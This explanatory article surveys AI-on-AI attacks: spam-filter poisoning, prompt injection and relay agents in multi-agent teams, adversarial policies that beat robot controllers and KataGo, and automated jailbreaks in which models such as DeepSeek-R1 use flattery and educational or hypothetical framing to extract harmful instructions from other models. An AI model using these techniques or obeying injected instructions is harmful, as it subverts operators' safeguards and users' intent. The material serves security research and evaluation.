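# AI systems attacking other AI systems: the known cases and the late start of the research

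## What it means for one AI system to attack another

One AI system attacks another when it produces or passes on inputs that make the second system behave in ways its owner or user did not intend. In an early example, the programmer John Graham-Cumming showed at the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004 that one machine-learning spam filter could find the words that get a message past another filter.

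Spam filters of that period learned from messages the user had sorted into two piles, spam and legitimate, by counting how often each word occurred in each pile. In an example from Computerworld's *Outwitting spammers*, "the" occurs equally in both piles and gets a neutral 50%, while a word that occurs only in spam gets 100%. For each new message, the filter combined the fifteen most extreme word values into one score. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham reported that a filter of this kind missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000.

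The usual way to combine the words' spam probabilities is to multiply them, then divide that product by the sum of itself and the product of the opposite probabilities (1 minus each value). Two words at 0.99 give a score of 0.9999. Adding two words at 0.01 lowers the score to 0.5, and adding a third lowers it to 0.01. A spammer who knew the recipient's innocent words, those with low spam probabilities, could therefore use them to cancel out the words that suggest spam. Graham thought this impossible, because the most innocent words (those about a person's friends, work and interests) differ for every user.

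Graham-Cumming tested that belief on POPFile, a filter he had written. Graham-Cumming (2006) recalled in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* that only 0.04% of the messages he padded with random words got through. He then put a web bug in each message, a remote image that shows the sender when somebody's mail program loads it, so he could see which messages had arrived. Whenever one did, he trained a second filter on the words he had added to it. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that would get a spam delivered. Coding Horror's blog post about the talk, *POPFile vs. POPFile*, described the contest as POPFile against an "evil" POPFile.

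Both filters were learned systems, which computed their own numbers from examples instead of following a written rule for what spam is. Such a system makes errors wherever its numbers fit the examples but not the thing it is meant to recognise. POPFile's numbers were about words, regardless of order or meaning. In the mailing-list post *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming (2004) wrote that filters of this type will "accept a hammy word no matter where it appears" ("ham" is legitimate mail). The owner of a learned system has no list of its errors, but an attacker can find them without one if he or she can submit inputs, see the results and use a program to choose the next attempt.

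The 2004 attack was laborious and easy to stop, since blocking remote images cut off the feedback. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), thought it impractical against one person, though perhaps useful against a large group that shared a single filter. In their own experiment, the result depended heavily on the filter. When they added 100 common English words to a short spam message, SpamBayes passed 943 of 1,000 versions as legitimate mail, while CRM114 caught every one. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, found that an attacker without feedback could still get half of the currently blocked spam past two types of filter by adding words typical of legitimate mail. Regularly retraining the filters also stopped these attacks.

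### Agents and the ways into them

Most of the recent attacks target language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running tools, writing files or sending messages, rather than only producing text. A coding agent, for example, reads a bug report, edits the program, runs the tests and uses the result to decide what to do next. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on such systems, includes this loop in its definition of an agent.

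Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when their outputs affect one another through messages, shared memory, joint decisions or delegated tasks. In a travel service, one agent might split up a customer's request and send the parts to a flight agent and a hotel agent. In *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together*, a review of 197 works, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) count participants as separate if others can address them separately, even when they all run on the same model. They exclude a single agent that samples several answers or criticises its own drafts.

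A system's attack surface is every point at which an attacker can feed something into it or influence it. For POPFile this was mainly the text of incoming mail. For an agent it includes web pages, emails, documents, tool descriptions, stored memory, add-on skills and messages from other agents. Truong-Le and colleagues stress that the attacker's text may enter at one point and take effect at another, for example when an agent stores a planted note in memory and recalls it in a later session.

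A jailbreak gets a model to produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. With the "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompt, which SecurityWeek mentions as a real-world case, the user asks the model to play a character with no rules. The attacker in a jailbreak is the user. In prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone else, who places instructions in material the AI reads so that it obeys them as if they came from its user. The Record describes how a job applicant could hide a sentence in a CV that tells an automated screening system to approve the CV. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV, but the system may treat the hidden sentence as a command.

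### Why a language model has no firm line between instructions and data

When the programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in 2022, he compared it to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A carelessly written website inserts whatever a visitor types directly into a database command, so if the visitor types a fragment of a command instead of a name, the database runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, in which the program fixes the structure of the command before adding the visitor's input, so the database cannot read the input as a command. This solution depends on SQL's grammar, which lets a parser tell code from data. Natural language has no such grammar, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains, and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

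A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the web page it has just fetched as one stream of tokens. Developers mark the parts with delimiters and labels, but these marks are only more tokens in the stream. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes them as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, says that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them.

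*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible for models that process instructions and data in one shared representation with no enforced separation. Part of the argument is that such a model cannot reliably determine where a piece of text came from once everything has the same form. Untrusted text also enters the computation that determines what the model does, because attention, the mechanism that lets tokens influence one another, runs over all the text. Finally, an attacker can word the same order in infinitely many ways, and training can cover only a finite number of them.

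The theorem does not establish how often attacks succeed against a well-defended system. The paper compares the problem to buffer overflows, an old class of memory error that programmers contained only after decades of layered defences. The proof would not apply to a model with separate channels for instructions and data, but some attacks would probably still work against it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that an agent can come to harm without obeying any outside instruction, by copying false data from an untrusted source into a tool call.

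### Attacking system, target system and relay agent

An AI can play three roles in an attack. The attacking system devises the attack or carries it out. The target system is the AI whose behaviour the attack is meant to change. A relay agent is a manipulated AI that passes the attack on to another AI. In the 2004 attack, the second filter was the attacking system, POPFile was the target, and there was no relay agent.

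Relay agents appear once agents work in teams. Yang and colleagues trace an example step by step. One agent reads hostile content from outside the team and passes it on in its report. The report reaches another agent that can run code or send email, and that agent acts on the content. Each handover looks legitimate on its own because the message comes from a trusted member of the team. Someone would have to trace the content back to its origin to see that the instruction came from an outsider.

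An attack counts here whether a person uses one AI against another, as Graham-Cumming did, or an AI acts on its own. An attack that a person wrote by hand also counts if one AI relays it to another. A jailbreak that a person types into a chatbot does not count, because the only AI involved is the target. An AI's attack on ordinary software does not count either. This excludes the July 2026 incident that the evaluation group METR investigated, in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

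### When the interaction between agents matters

Truong-Le and colleagues class an attack as multi-agent only when interaction between agents is central to it. An attack on a team of agents may instead exploit a weakness in a single agent. This is the case if the agent obeys a malicious web page that it would also have obeyed when working alone.

Yang and colleagues turn this into a test. The researcher runs the attack, then runs it again without the relation between the agents, for instance by giving the job to a single agent. A failure that stays much the same is *inherited*. If the failure can happen without the interaction, but the interaction makes it more likely, more lasting or more damaging, it is *interaction-amplified*. A failure that occurs only when agents or steps combine is *composition-induced*. A *structurally multi-agent* effect concerns something that a lone agent cannot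 have, such as an honest majority. In that case, removing the relation would also remove the thing under study, so the researcher has to keep the group and vary something within it.

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, with a malicious user as the attacker. They gave 100 harmful browser tasks to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, first as a single agent and then as a team under a coordinator. The single agent completed 10% of the tasks, while a team with two specialists completed 38% and one with four completed 31%, so this is an amplified effect. The coordinator split a request that the single agent refused into separate browser actions, and the specialists carried them out without seeing the whole request. However, a team whose coordinator took back control after every action completed only 3% of the tasks, fewer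 than the single agent.

On 44 desktop tasks in the same study, the single agent and two of the team designs each completed two (4.5%). The equal rates are consistent with an inherited effect, but the evidence is thin. Two tasks is a small number, and the same set-ups completed at most 2% of the harmless desktop tasks, so they may have been incapable rather than safe.

In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) studied a composition-induced effect by splitting an attack into two harmless-looking pieces: a trigger phrase in the user's request and a doctored template (hidden standing text) in one of the agents that might receive the request. They tested the system with neither piece, each piece alone, and both. After they tuned the placement of the pieces, the attack worked in 60% to 65% of runs with both present, averaged over three ways of connecting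 the agents. The attack depended less on having both pieces than the paper's conclusion suggests, since in some tuned set-ups the template alone triggered the behaviour in 40% or 50% of runs. A run counted as a success if the agent printed an agreed marker, so these rates measure how often the behaviour was triggered, not whether it caused damage.

Information can combine in the same way. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) studies attackers who question several agents, get an innocuous answer from each, and combine the answers to infer a private fact that no agent disclosed.

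Voting is the simplest structural case. According to a classical result in distributed computing, a group that includes members who behave arbitrarily is guaranteed to reach sound agreement only if those members make up less than a third of it, or *f* < *n*/3 for *f* faulty members among *n*. A group of seven can therefore tolerate two. With three malicious agents, the example that Yang and colleagues use, the guarantee no longer holds, though the attack may still fail. This experiment has no single-agent version, so a researcher would instead compare groups of seven with different numbers of malicious members.

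Yang and colleagues found 21 published evaluations that dealt with inherited or amplified effects, and only six included a run with a single agent. The other 15 showed that an attack works against a particular team of agents, but not whether it would have worked just as well on one agent alone.

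## Game-playing programs trained to defeat one opponent, 2019 to the present

Graham-Cumming's second spam filter learned which words worked on one target. From 2019, researchers used reinforcement learning to do something similar against game-playing programs. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives rewards for good results and gradually favours the actions that earn more. This training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An adversarial policy is one trained to make a particular opponent fail.

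Earlier attacks on such programs tampered with their input. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), for example, did this to programs playing four Atari games. Outside the laboratory, an attacker can seldom do this. A hostile driver can swerve in front of a self-driving car but cannot edit the pixels in its camera image. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues therefore asked whether an attacker could succeed just by playing against the program.

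### How the opponent becomes part of the environment

In a two-player game, what happens next depends on the current state *s*, the attacker's action *a* and the target's action *b*. Let *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *b*) be the probability that the game then moves to state *s′*. Learning to play is hard partly because the other player may be learning too. Gleave and colleagues removed this difficulty by holding the target's policy π fixed, as developers do when they finish training a system and release it. The target then chooses *b* with the same probabilities whenever it meets the same state, so the attacker can average over its choices:

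*T*₁(*s′* | *s*, *a*) = Σ_b π(*b* | *s*) · *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *b*)

For robots, whose movements vary continuously, the sum becomes an integral. The attacker's rewards reduce in the same way. Since *T*₁ depends only on the state and the attacker's own action, the attacker faces an ordinary single-player problem in which the target is part of the environment, like gravity. The attacker does not need to know π or compute the sum. Each move the target makes is a sample from π, so the attacker can play many games and use any standard learning method to find the policy that earns the most reward.

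If a target in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an attacker that always plays paper wins 50% of rounds and loses 25%. No other policy does better against this target, but an opponent who notices the attacker's habit can win every round by playing scissors.

### Robots that fell over in front of an opponent on the floor

Gleave and colleagues attacked policies that earlier researchers had trained to control simulated robots. These targets had learned through self-play, practising against copies or older versions of the players in the same game. In *Kick and Defend*, one humanoid robot takes a penalty and another keeps goal. In *You Shall Not Pass*, a runner tries to reach a finishing line and a blocker tries to stop it. The other two games were sumo contests, one between humanoids and one between four-legged "ants". The targets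 had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many, in about eight hours on four processor cores.

The attacking blocker in *You Shall Not Pass* stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. This attacker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. The attacking goalkeeper in *Kick and Defend* also stayed on the ground, and it beat most of the targets more often than normal goalkeepers did.

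In the sumo game, a wrestler loses by falling, so the attacker knelt in the middle of the ring. One of the three humanoid targets fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The attacker won 62% and 45% of games against the other two, a lower share than normal opponents won, and it did poorly against the ants. Gleave and colleagues attribute the difference between humanoids and ants to how much of the target's input the attacker controls, which is 24 numbers for the position of a humanoid's joints and 15 for an ant's. This explanation is plausible, but the two bodies also differ in other ways.

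The targets had never seen an opponent behave so strangely, but strangeness alone did not explain most of their failures. When the researchers tried opponents that moved at random or not at all, these won 30% to 50% of games in *Kick and Defend* but less than 1% in the other games.

In a second test, the researchers "masked" the runner in *You Shall Not Pass* by replacing what it observed of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value. This made the runner worse against a normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. Against the attacker, however, the masked runner won 99% of games, which showed that the attack had depended on what the runner observed of its opponent.

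Retraining the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner retrained only against the attacker lost its ability to play against a normal blocker, while one retrained against both lost 57% of games to the normal blocker, up from 48%. Gleave and colleagues then repeated their attack on the retrained runners, and the new attackers won at least as often as the first had, this time by lying where the runner would trip over them. The researchers found this somewhat encouraging because the new attackers had to obstruct the runner physically and could no longer just confuse it.

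### The attack on KataGo

The simulated robots were not very good at their games, so a stronger player might have been safe. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an opposing group by filling the last empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass. The Go program KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network takes in a position and estimates the probability of each next move and the chance of winning. The program can also search, following promising lines of play and evaluating the positions they lead to. Search is measured in visits, each roughly one position examined. Wang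 and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human with more than about 128 visits per move.

As in the robot experiments, the researchers kept the target, KataGo, fixed. They trained a much smaller network against it, using only the attacker's own moves as training data because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When an ordinary Go program searches ahead, it assumes its opponent would play as it does, but the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A new network would lose every game to KataGo at full strength and learn little from the results, so training began against early, weak versions. Each time the attacker won often enough, it moved on, first to later versions and then to versions with more search.

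The first attacker exploited the scoring at the end of the game. It secured one corner and left stray stones in the large area that KataGo controlled. When KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, and under the scoring rules KataGo got no points for the area containing the stray stones. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Human players would normally agree to remove such stones before counting, but Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo had trained on these rules and that they had configured it to play by them. The attacker won only 15% of games once KataGo used 8 visits per move, and a hand-written rule against early passing stopped the attack completely.

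The researchers then repeated the attack on the patched program and got an attacker with a different and much stronger method. Its training took 2,223 days of computing on one Nvidia V100 processor, about 14% of the estimate for KataGo. An earlier version, at 7.6%, already won 94% of games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits. The final attacker, which itself used 600 visits per move, achieved these results:

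| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched against early passing | 1 (no search) | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched against early passing | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so they could be off by ten percentage points or more. Search clearly helps, but KataGo still lost most of the games at 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

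### The encircled group

The attacker won by capturing one very large group of KataGo's stones. It first placed a few stones that appeared lost, and KataGo surrounded them with a ring of its own. The attacker then slowly enclosed the ring from the outside and captured all of it at once.

In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, the attacker set up the inner stones at move 20 and began the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that even a player with a few months' experience might have found. In most games of this kind, the network estimated KataGo's chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the last move before it.

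David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs like it have trouble judging whether a group is safe when it loops round and connects to itself, which is rare in normal play. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical positions, one with such a ring and one in which changing one or two stones had broken it. The change barely affected the score or the best next move, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

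The researchers also tested how much search KataGo needed to avoid the mistake. They took ten games that KataGo had lost while using 1,600 visits and had it search again from the last position it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of the ten. But the fully trained attacker had learned to set deeper traps. In five positions from games the attacker had won when KataGo was using a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

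People can also use the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the paper, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot available on a public Go server. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone.

The attacker had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. People who used the ring did better than the attacker. Pelrine beat Leela Zero with it, and other players have since beaten ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

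### How a program can beat a champion and lose to amateurs

The attacker is bad at Go. One of the paper's authors, a novice, beat it as both Black and White. A public version played more than 2,300 games on the Go server and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level.

The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and human amateurs beat the attacker. As with rock, paper and scissors, the three cannot be ranked so that each beats everyone below it. The attacker gives up almost everything else to set one trap, and amateurs avoid it by capturing the inner stones before the attacker can close the outer ring.

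Researchers had reasons to expect that a program as strong as KataGo would not have such a weakness. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that as players of games like Go improve, the stronger player beats the weaker one more consistently. In theory, idealised forms of self-play also lead to a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real self-play is not guaranteed to reach one. Both players in KataGo's training games used the same network, so if it misjudged rings, neither was likely to exploit the mistake.

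A player's rating measures its average results against the opponents it happens to meet. Its *exploitability* measures how much it loses to the opponent best able to beat it. KataGo's high average is therefore little evidence of how it does in the worst case, which is what matters when an opponent is free to look for it. Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions, but a successful attack gives a lower bound.

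The amount of computing used in the attack also matters, because anyone who used as much as KataGo's developers did could train an equally good program and win half the games without finding any special weakness. Wang and colleagues therefore report the attacker's training as a share of KataGo's and stress that the attacker loses to amateurs. Both facts indicate that it found a flaw in KataGo and did not just become a better player.

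### Did the attacker have unrealistic access?

These attackers had advantages that a real attacker might not have. In the robot experiments, the attacker could play the target any number of times and see its actions. Wang and colleagues also let the attacker run KataGo's network on any position, though not read its weights. The strongest attacker needed about a million training games. The target also never changed in response, whereas the operator of an online service could limit the number of games, notice a strange opponent or update the program.

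The objection is weak for KataGo, which is open source, so anyone can run a private copy. It is also weak for any program that a company sells for customers to run on their own computers. The objection is stronger for a closed system, but the results on other programs partly answer it. The attacker had no access to Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo during training, and FineArt is closed source. An attacker can therefore find a weakness in an open program and try it on a closed one. The trained attacker won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, but human players, who understood the idea and could adapt it, were much more successful. Extensive access seems to have been necessary only for discovering the trick.

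### Defences, and new attacks on each

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They chose Go partly because it should be an easy case. An attacker can only place stones or pass, and the defence against the ring is easy to explain to a novice.

Wu introduced the first defence in December 2022, when he began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-picked positions with a ring in them. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 400 games against KataGo with 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and Tseng and colleagues did the same against newer versions of KataGo.

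In the second defence, the researchers retrained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained a new attacker against the retrained KataGo, and did this nine times. The third defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbouring patches, and Wu had suggested that this might make it hard to judge a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals.

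The table shows how newly trained attackers did against each defence. The last column gives the total computing used to produce the attacker as a share of that used to produce the target.

| Defence | Attack | Target's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Share of target's computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
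| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Ring, last attacker in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
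| Nine rounds of retraining | Ring, separately trained "atari" attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Ring, separately trained "stalling" attacker | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Each defence worked well against attacks that the program had already faced. After Wu added positions from the two attacks on the December 2023 network to the training data, the ring attack's success rate fell from 65% to 3% of games, and the gift attack's fell from 91% to none in 200. But the attacker that won 75% of games against the May 2024 network, using a larger, more oblong ring, took only 293 more processor-days to train.

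The gift attack was the only one that did not use a ring of stones. KataGo needlessly offered two stones, and after the attacker took them, a rule against repeating an earlier board position stopped KataGo from capturing back. As a result, a dead group of the attacker's stones came back to life. The mistake is strange because KataGo's network receives information about which moves this rule forbids.

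The nine rounds of retraining gave some protection. The "atari" attacker (in Go, a stone is in atari when the opponent can capture it on the next move) won 81% of games when the target used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The win rate of the "stalling" attacker, which began by passing several times, fell from 91% to 5%. The last attacker in the series still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, so the weakness remained. The retrained program was also weaker than the 2022 version of KataGo from which it had started, losing 66% of their games when each used 4,096 visits.

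The attacker used against the vision transformer was trained with more than four times as much computing as its target, which qualifies the result. Most of that computing went into the original attack on KataGo, and the extra training took less than the target's own. The original attacker also won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits without any extra training, so convolutional networks are not the whole explanation. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, names self-play training and the nature of the game as possible causes. A human would hardly notice the differences between the rings, and someone who can defend against one can defend against nearly all of them, but the retrained programs learned each variant without learning the general idea.

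### Work since 2024

Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger and stronger KataGo networks released from May 2024 onward, because their attack software would have needed substantial changes. They mention another group's study, in which a network combining convolutional and transformer layers handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network did but still made mistakes. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or updating the target while an attacker is still learning to beat it. No one has yet shown that either method enables a top Go program to withstand a newly trained attacker.

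Another obstacle is the amount of computation needed to find attacks to train against. In the nine rounds of retraining, the attackers took 5,114 processor-days and the defence took only 282. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for weaknesses using less computation. It searches for a diverse collection of game situations in which a given program performs badly, without training an attacker. Tseng and colleagues think a defence would need a larger and more varied supply of such failures, but it is not yet known whether that would be enough for Go.

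Wang and colleagues acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable, but a small experiment in another field produced the same pattern. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) pitted a trained attacker against a neural network that identifies errors in a quantum computer. Retraining the network cut the attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2% and lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary data from about 96% to 94.5%. The attacker then adapted and found a weak point that the retraining had not covered.

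## Language models that talk other models out of their safety training

To attack a robot or a Go program, researchers had to train a new player against one opponent. An attack on a language model can start from another language model, which already writes persuasive text and may need only instructions. The attacking model looks for a wording, or a whole conversation, that gets the target to answer a request it would normally refuse, such as a request for help building a bomb.

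Developers first used such attacks to test their own models. In red teaming, testers attack a system to find its faults, and in automated red teaming an AI does the attacking. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, tested a DeepMind chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They also used Gopher as the attacker. It wrote half a million questions, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's answers (3.7%) as offensive. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the attacker for questions that drew offensive answers. The flagged share rose above 40%, but the attacker, like those in Go, kept repeating a trick that worked, and 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible".

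That chatbot had only a written introduction to steer its behaviour and had not been trained to refuse. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, compared several types of model at 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Models trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types did not.

### The attacker-judge loop

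*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, a method that runs three models in a loop: an attacker, a target and a judge. The researcher gives the attacker advice on persuasion and a goal, such as getting a tutorial that the target ought to refuse. The attacker writes a message, the target answers it, and the judge decides whether the answer meets the goal. If it does not, the attacker receives its own message, the answer and the verdict, and writes a new message. The loop stops at the first success or after a set number of rounds.

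Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these exchanges in parallel, with three rounds each, so the attacker had up to 90 tries at each goal. The attacker could only send text and read the replies. An older method, which searches for character strings that are often meaningless to a reader, used about 256,000 queries per goal.

The attacker was Mixtral, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Its success varied widely among targets from the same period. It met 88% of 100 goals against Vicuna, 73% against Gemini-Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4, but only 4% against Llama-2, 3% against Claude-1 and none against Claude-2.

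These rates also depend on the judge. Chao and colleagues compared the verdicts of six candidate judges with those of three human experts on 100 answers. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often (88%), but it counted 16% of the harmless answers as jailbreaks. The researchers would rather undercount successes than overcount them, so they chose Llama Guard, which counted only 7% of the harmless answers as jailbreaks but missed 47% of the real ones.

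### Four reasoning models against nine targets

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, replaced the loop with an ordinary conversation. Their attackers were four reasoning models, which before replying write a long plan that the target does not see. In PAIR the target saw each message on its own, but here it saw the whole conversation, so the attacker could start with innocent questions and escalate gradually.

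The researchers wrote 70 harmful requests, ten in each of seven areas: violence, cybercrime, other crimes, drugs, self-harm, poison, and weapons and explosives. They put each request in the attacker's instructions and never showed it directly to the target. Each of the four attackers talked to each of the nine targets for ten turns per request, for a total of 25,200 messages.

The researchers call the attackers autonomous because no person intervened after the start. However, the attackers had detailed instructions on how to spread a request over several turns, how to deal with refusals and which kinds of persuasion to try. When the researchers gave an attacker only a brief order to jailbreak the target, it did not appear able to succeed.

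Three models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3) acted as judges and rated every reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. The researchers rated 100 random replies themselves, and their average scores were very close to the judges' (an intraclass correlation of 0.925, where 1 is perfect agreement). The judges agreed only moderately with one another on exact scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also an attacker and a target, and Grok 3 was a target, so either may have been biased when rating conversations it took part in.

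The table shows the share of items on which each attacker, and each of seven targets, was involved in at least one top-scoring reply.

| Model | Role | Items out of 70 | Share of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Attacker | 63 | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | Attacker | 61 | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacker | 50 | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | Attacker | 9 | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Target | 63 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Target | 50 | 71% |
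| Qwen3 30B | Target | 50 | 71% |
| GPT-4o | Target | 43 | 61% |
| o4-mini | Target | 24 | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Target | 23 | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Target | 2 | 3% |

The other two targets were Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick. The attackers relied mostly on flattery and rapport, which appeared in about 85% of cases, and on presenting the request as educational (69%) or hypothetical (66%). These were largely the methods the instructions had suggested.

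The attackers differed in what they did once a target complied. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually thanked the target and stopped, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refused to continue because of its own safety training. Qwen3 235B failed mainly because it included its strategy in its messages to the target, or confused its role and began arguing for safety.

The study included two controls. In the first, the researchers sent the 70 requests directly to the targets. Even the most vulnerable target, DeepSeek-V3, gave a reply with the top harm score to only 4% of them, so the conversations made a large difference. In the second, DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, was the attacker on ten items. Only four of the 900 replies got the top score, and the average harm score was 0.885. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that advanced reasoning is essential for high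 success rates, but a single non-reasoning attacker is weak evidence for that, especially since Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, averaged only 0.55 in the main experiment.

### What the 97% figure counts

The headline result from Hagendorff and colleagues is an overall success rate of 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 items. An item counted as a success if any of the four attackers got a top-scoring reply from any of the nine targets in any of the ten turns. Each item therefore had 360 chances to succeed, ten in each of the 36 pairings of attacker and target.

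The rates in the table pool results in the same way. DeepSeek-R1's 90% means that it jailbroke at least one of the nine target models on 63 of the 70 items, not that it succeeded in 90% of its conversations. The confidence intervals in the study's preprint (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) support this reading because they fit a sample of 70 items.

These pooled rates limit how well a typical pairing can have done. An attacker cannot have broken more items with one target than with all nine together, and a target cannot have given way on more items to one attacker than to all four. The rate for a pairing is therefore at most the lower of the two models' rates in the table:

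- The nine pairings with Qwen3 235B as the attacker cannot exceed 13%.
- The other three attackers cannot exceed 34% against o4-mini, Llama 3.1 70B or Claude 4 Sonnet, which accounts for another nine pairings.

In at least half of the 36 pairings, the attacker broke about a third of the items or fewer. The average share of items broken across all 36 is at most about 47%, even if Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick gave way as often as the attackers' own rates allow. Claude 4 Sonnet gave way only twice across all four attackers. Some pairings were far more dangerous, and the preprint reports that the three successful attackers frequently averaged above 4.5 for their best reply per item against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

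Pooling results across pairings can greatly raise the success rate. If each of 36 pairings had an independent 10% chance of breaking an item, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9³⁶, or about 98%. Real pairings are not independent, because some items are harder than others for every attacker, but pooling still raises the rate.

The pooled figure is useful for judging whether someone with access to all these models could get the information from one of them. It does not show the operator of a single model how often an attack will work. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that its authors have since updated, repeats the figure of 97.14% as an overall success rate without explaining what it counts.

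### Comparing attack success rates

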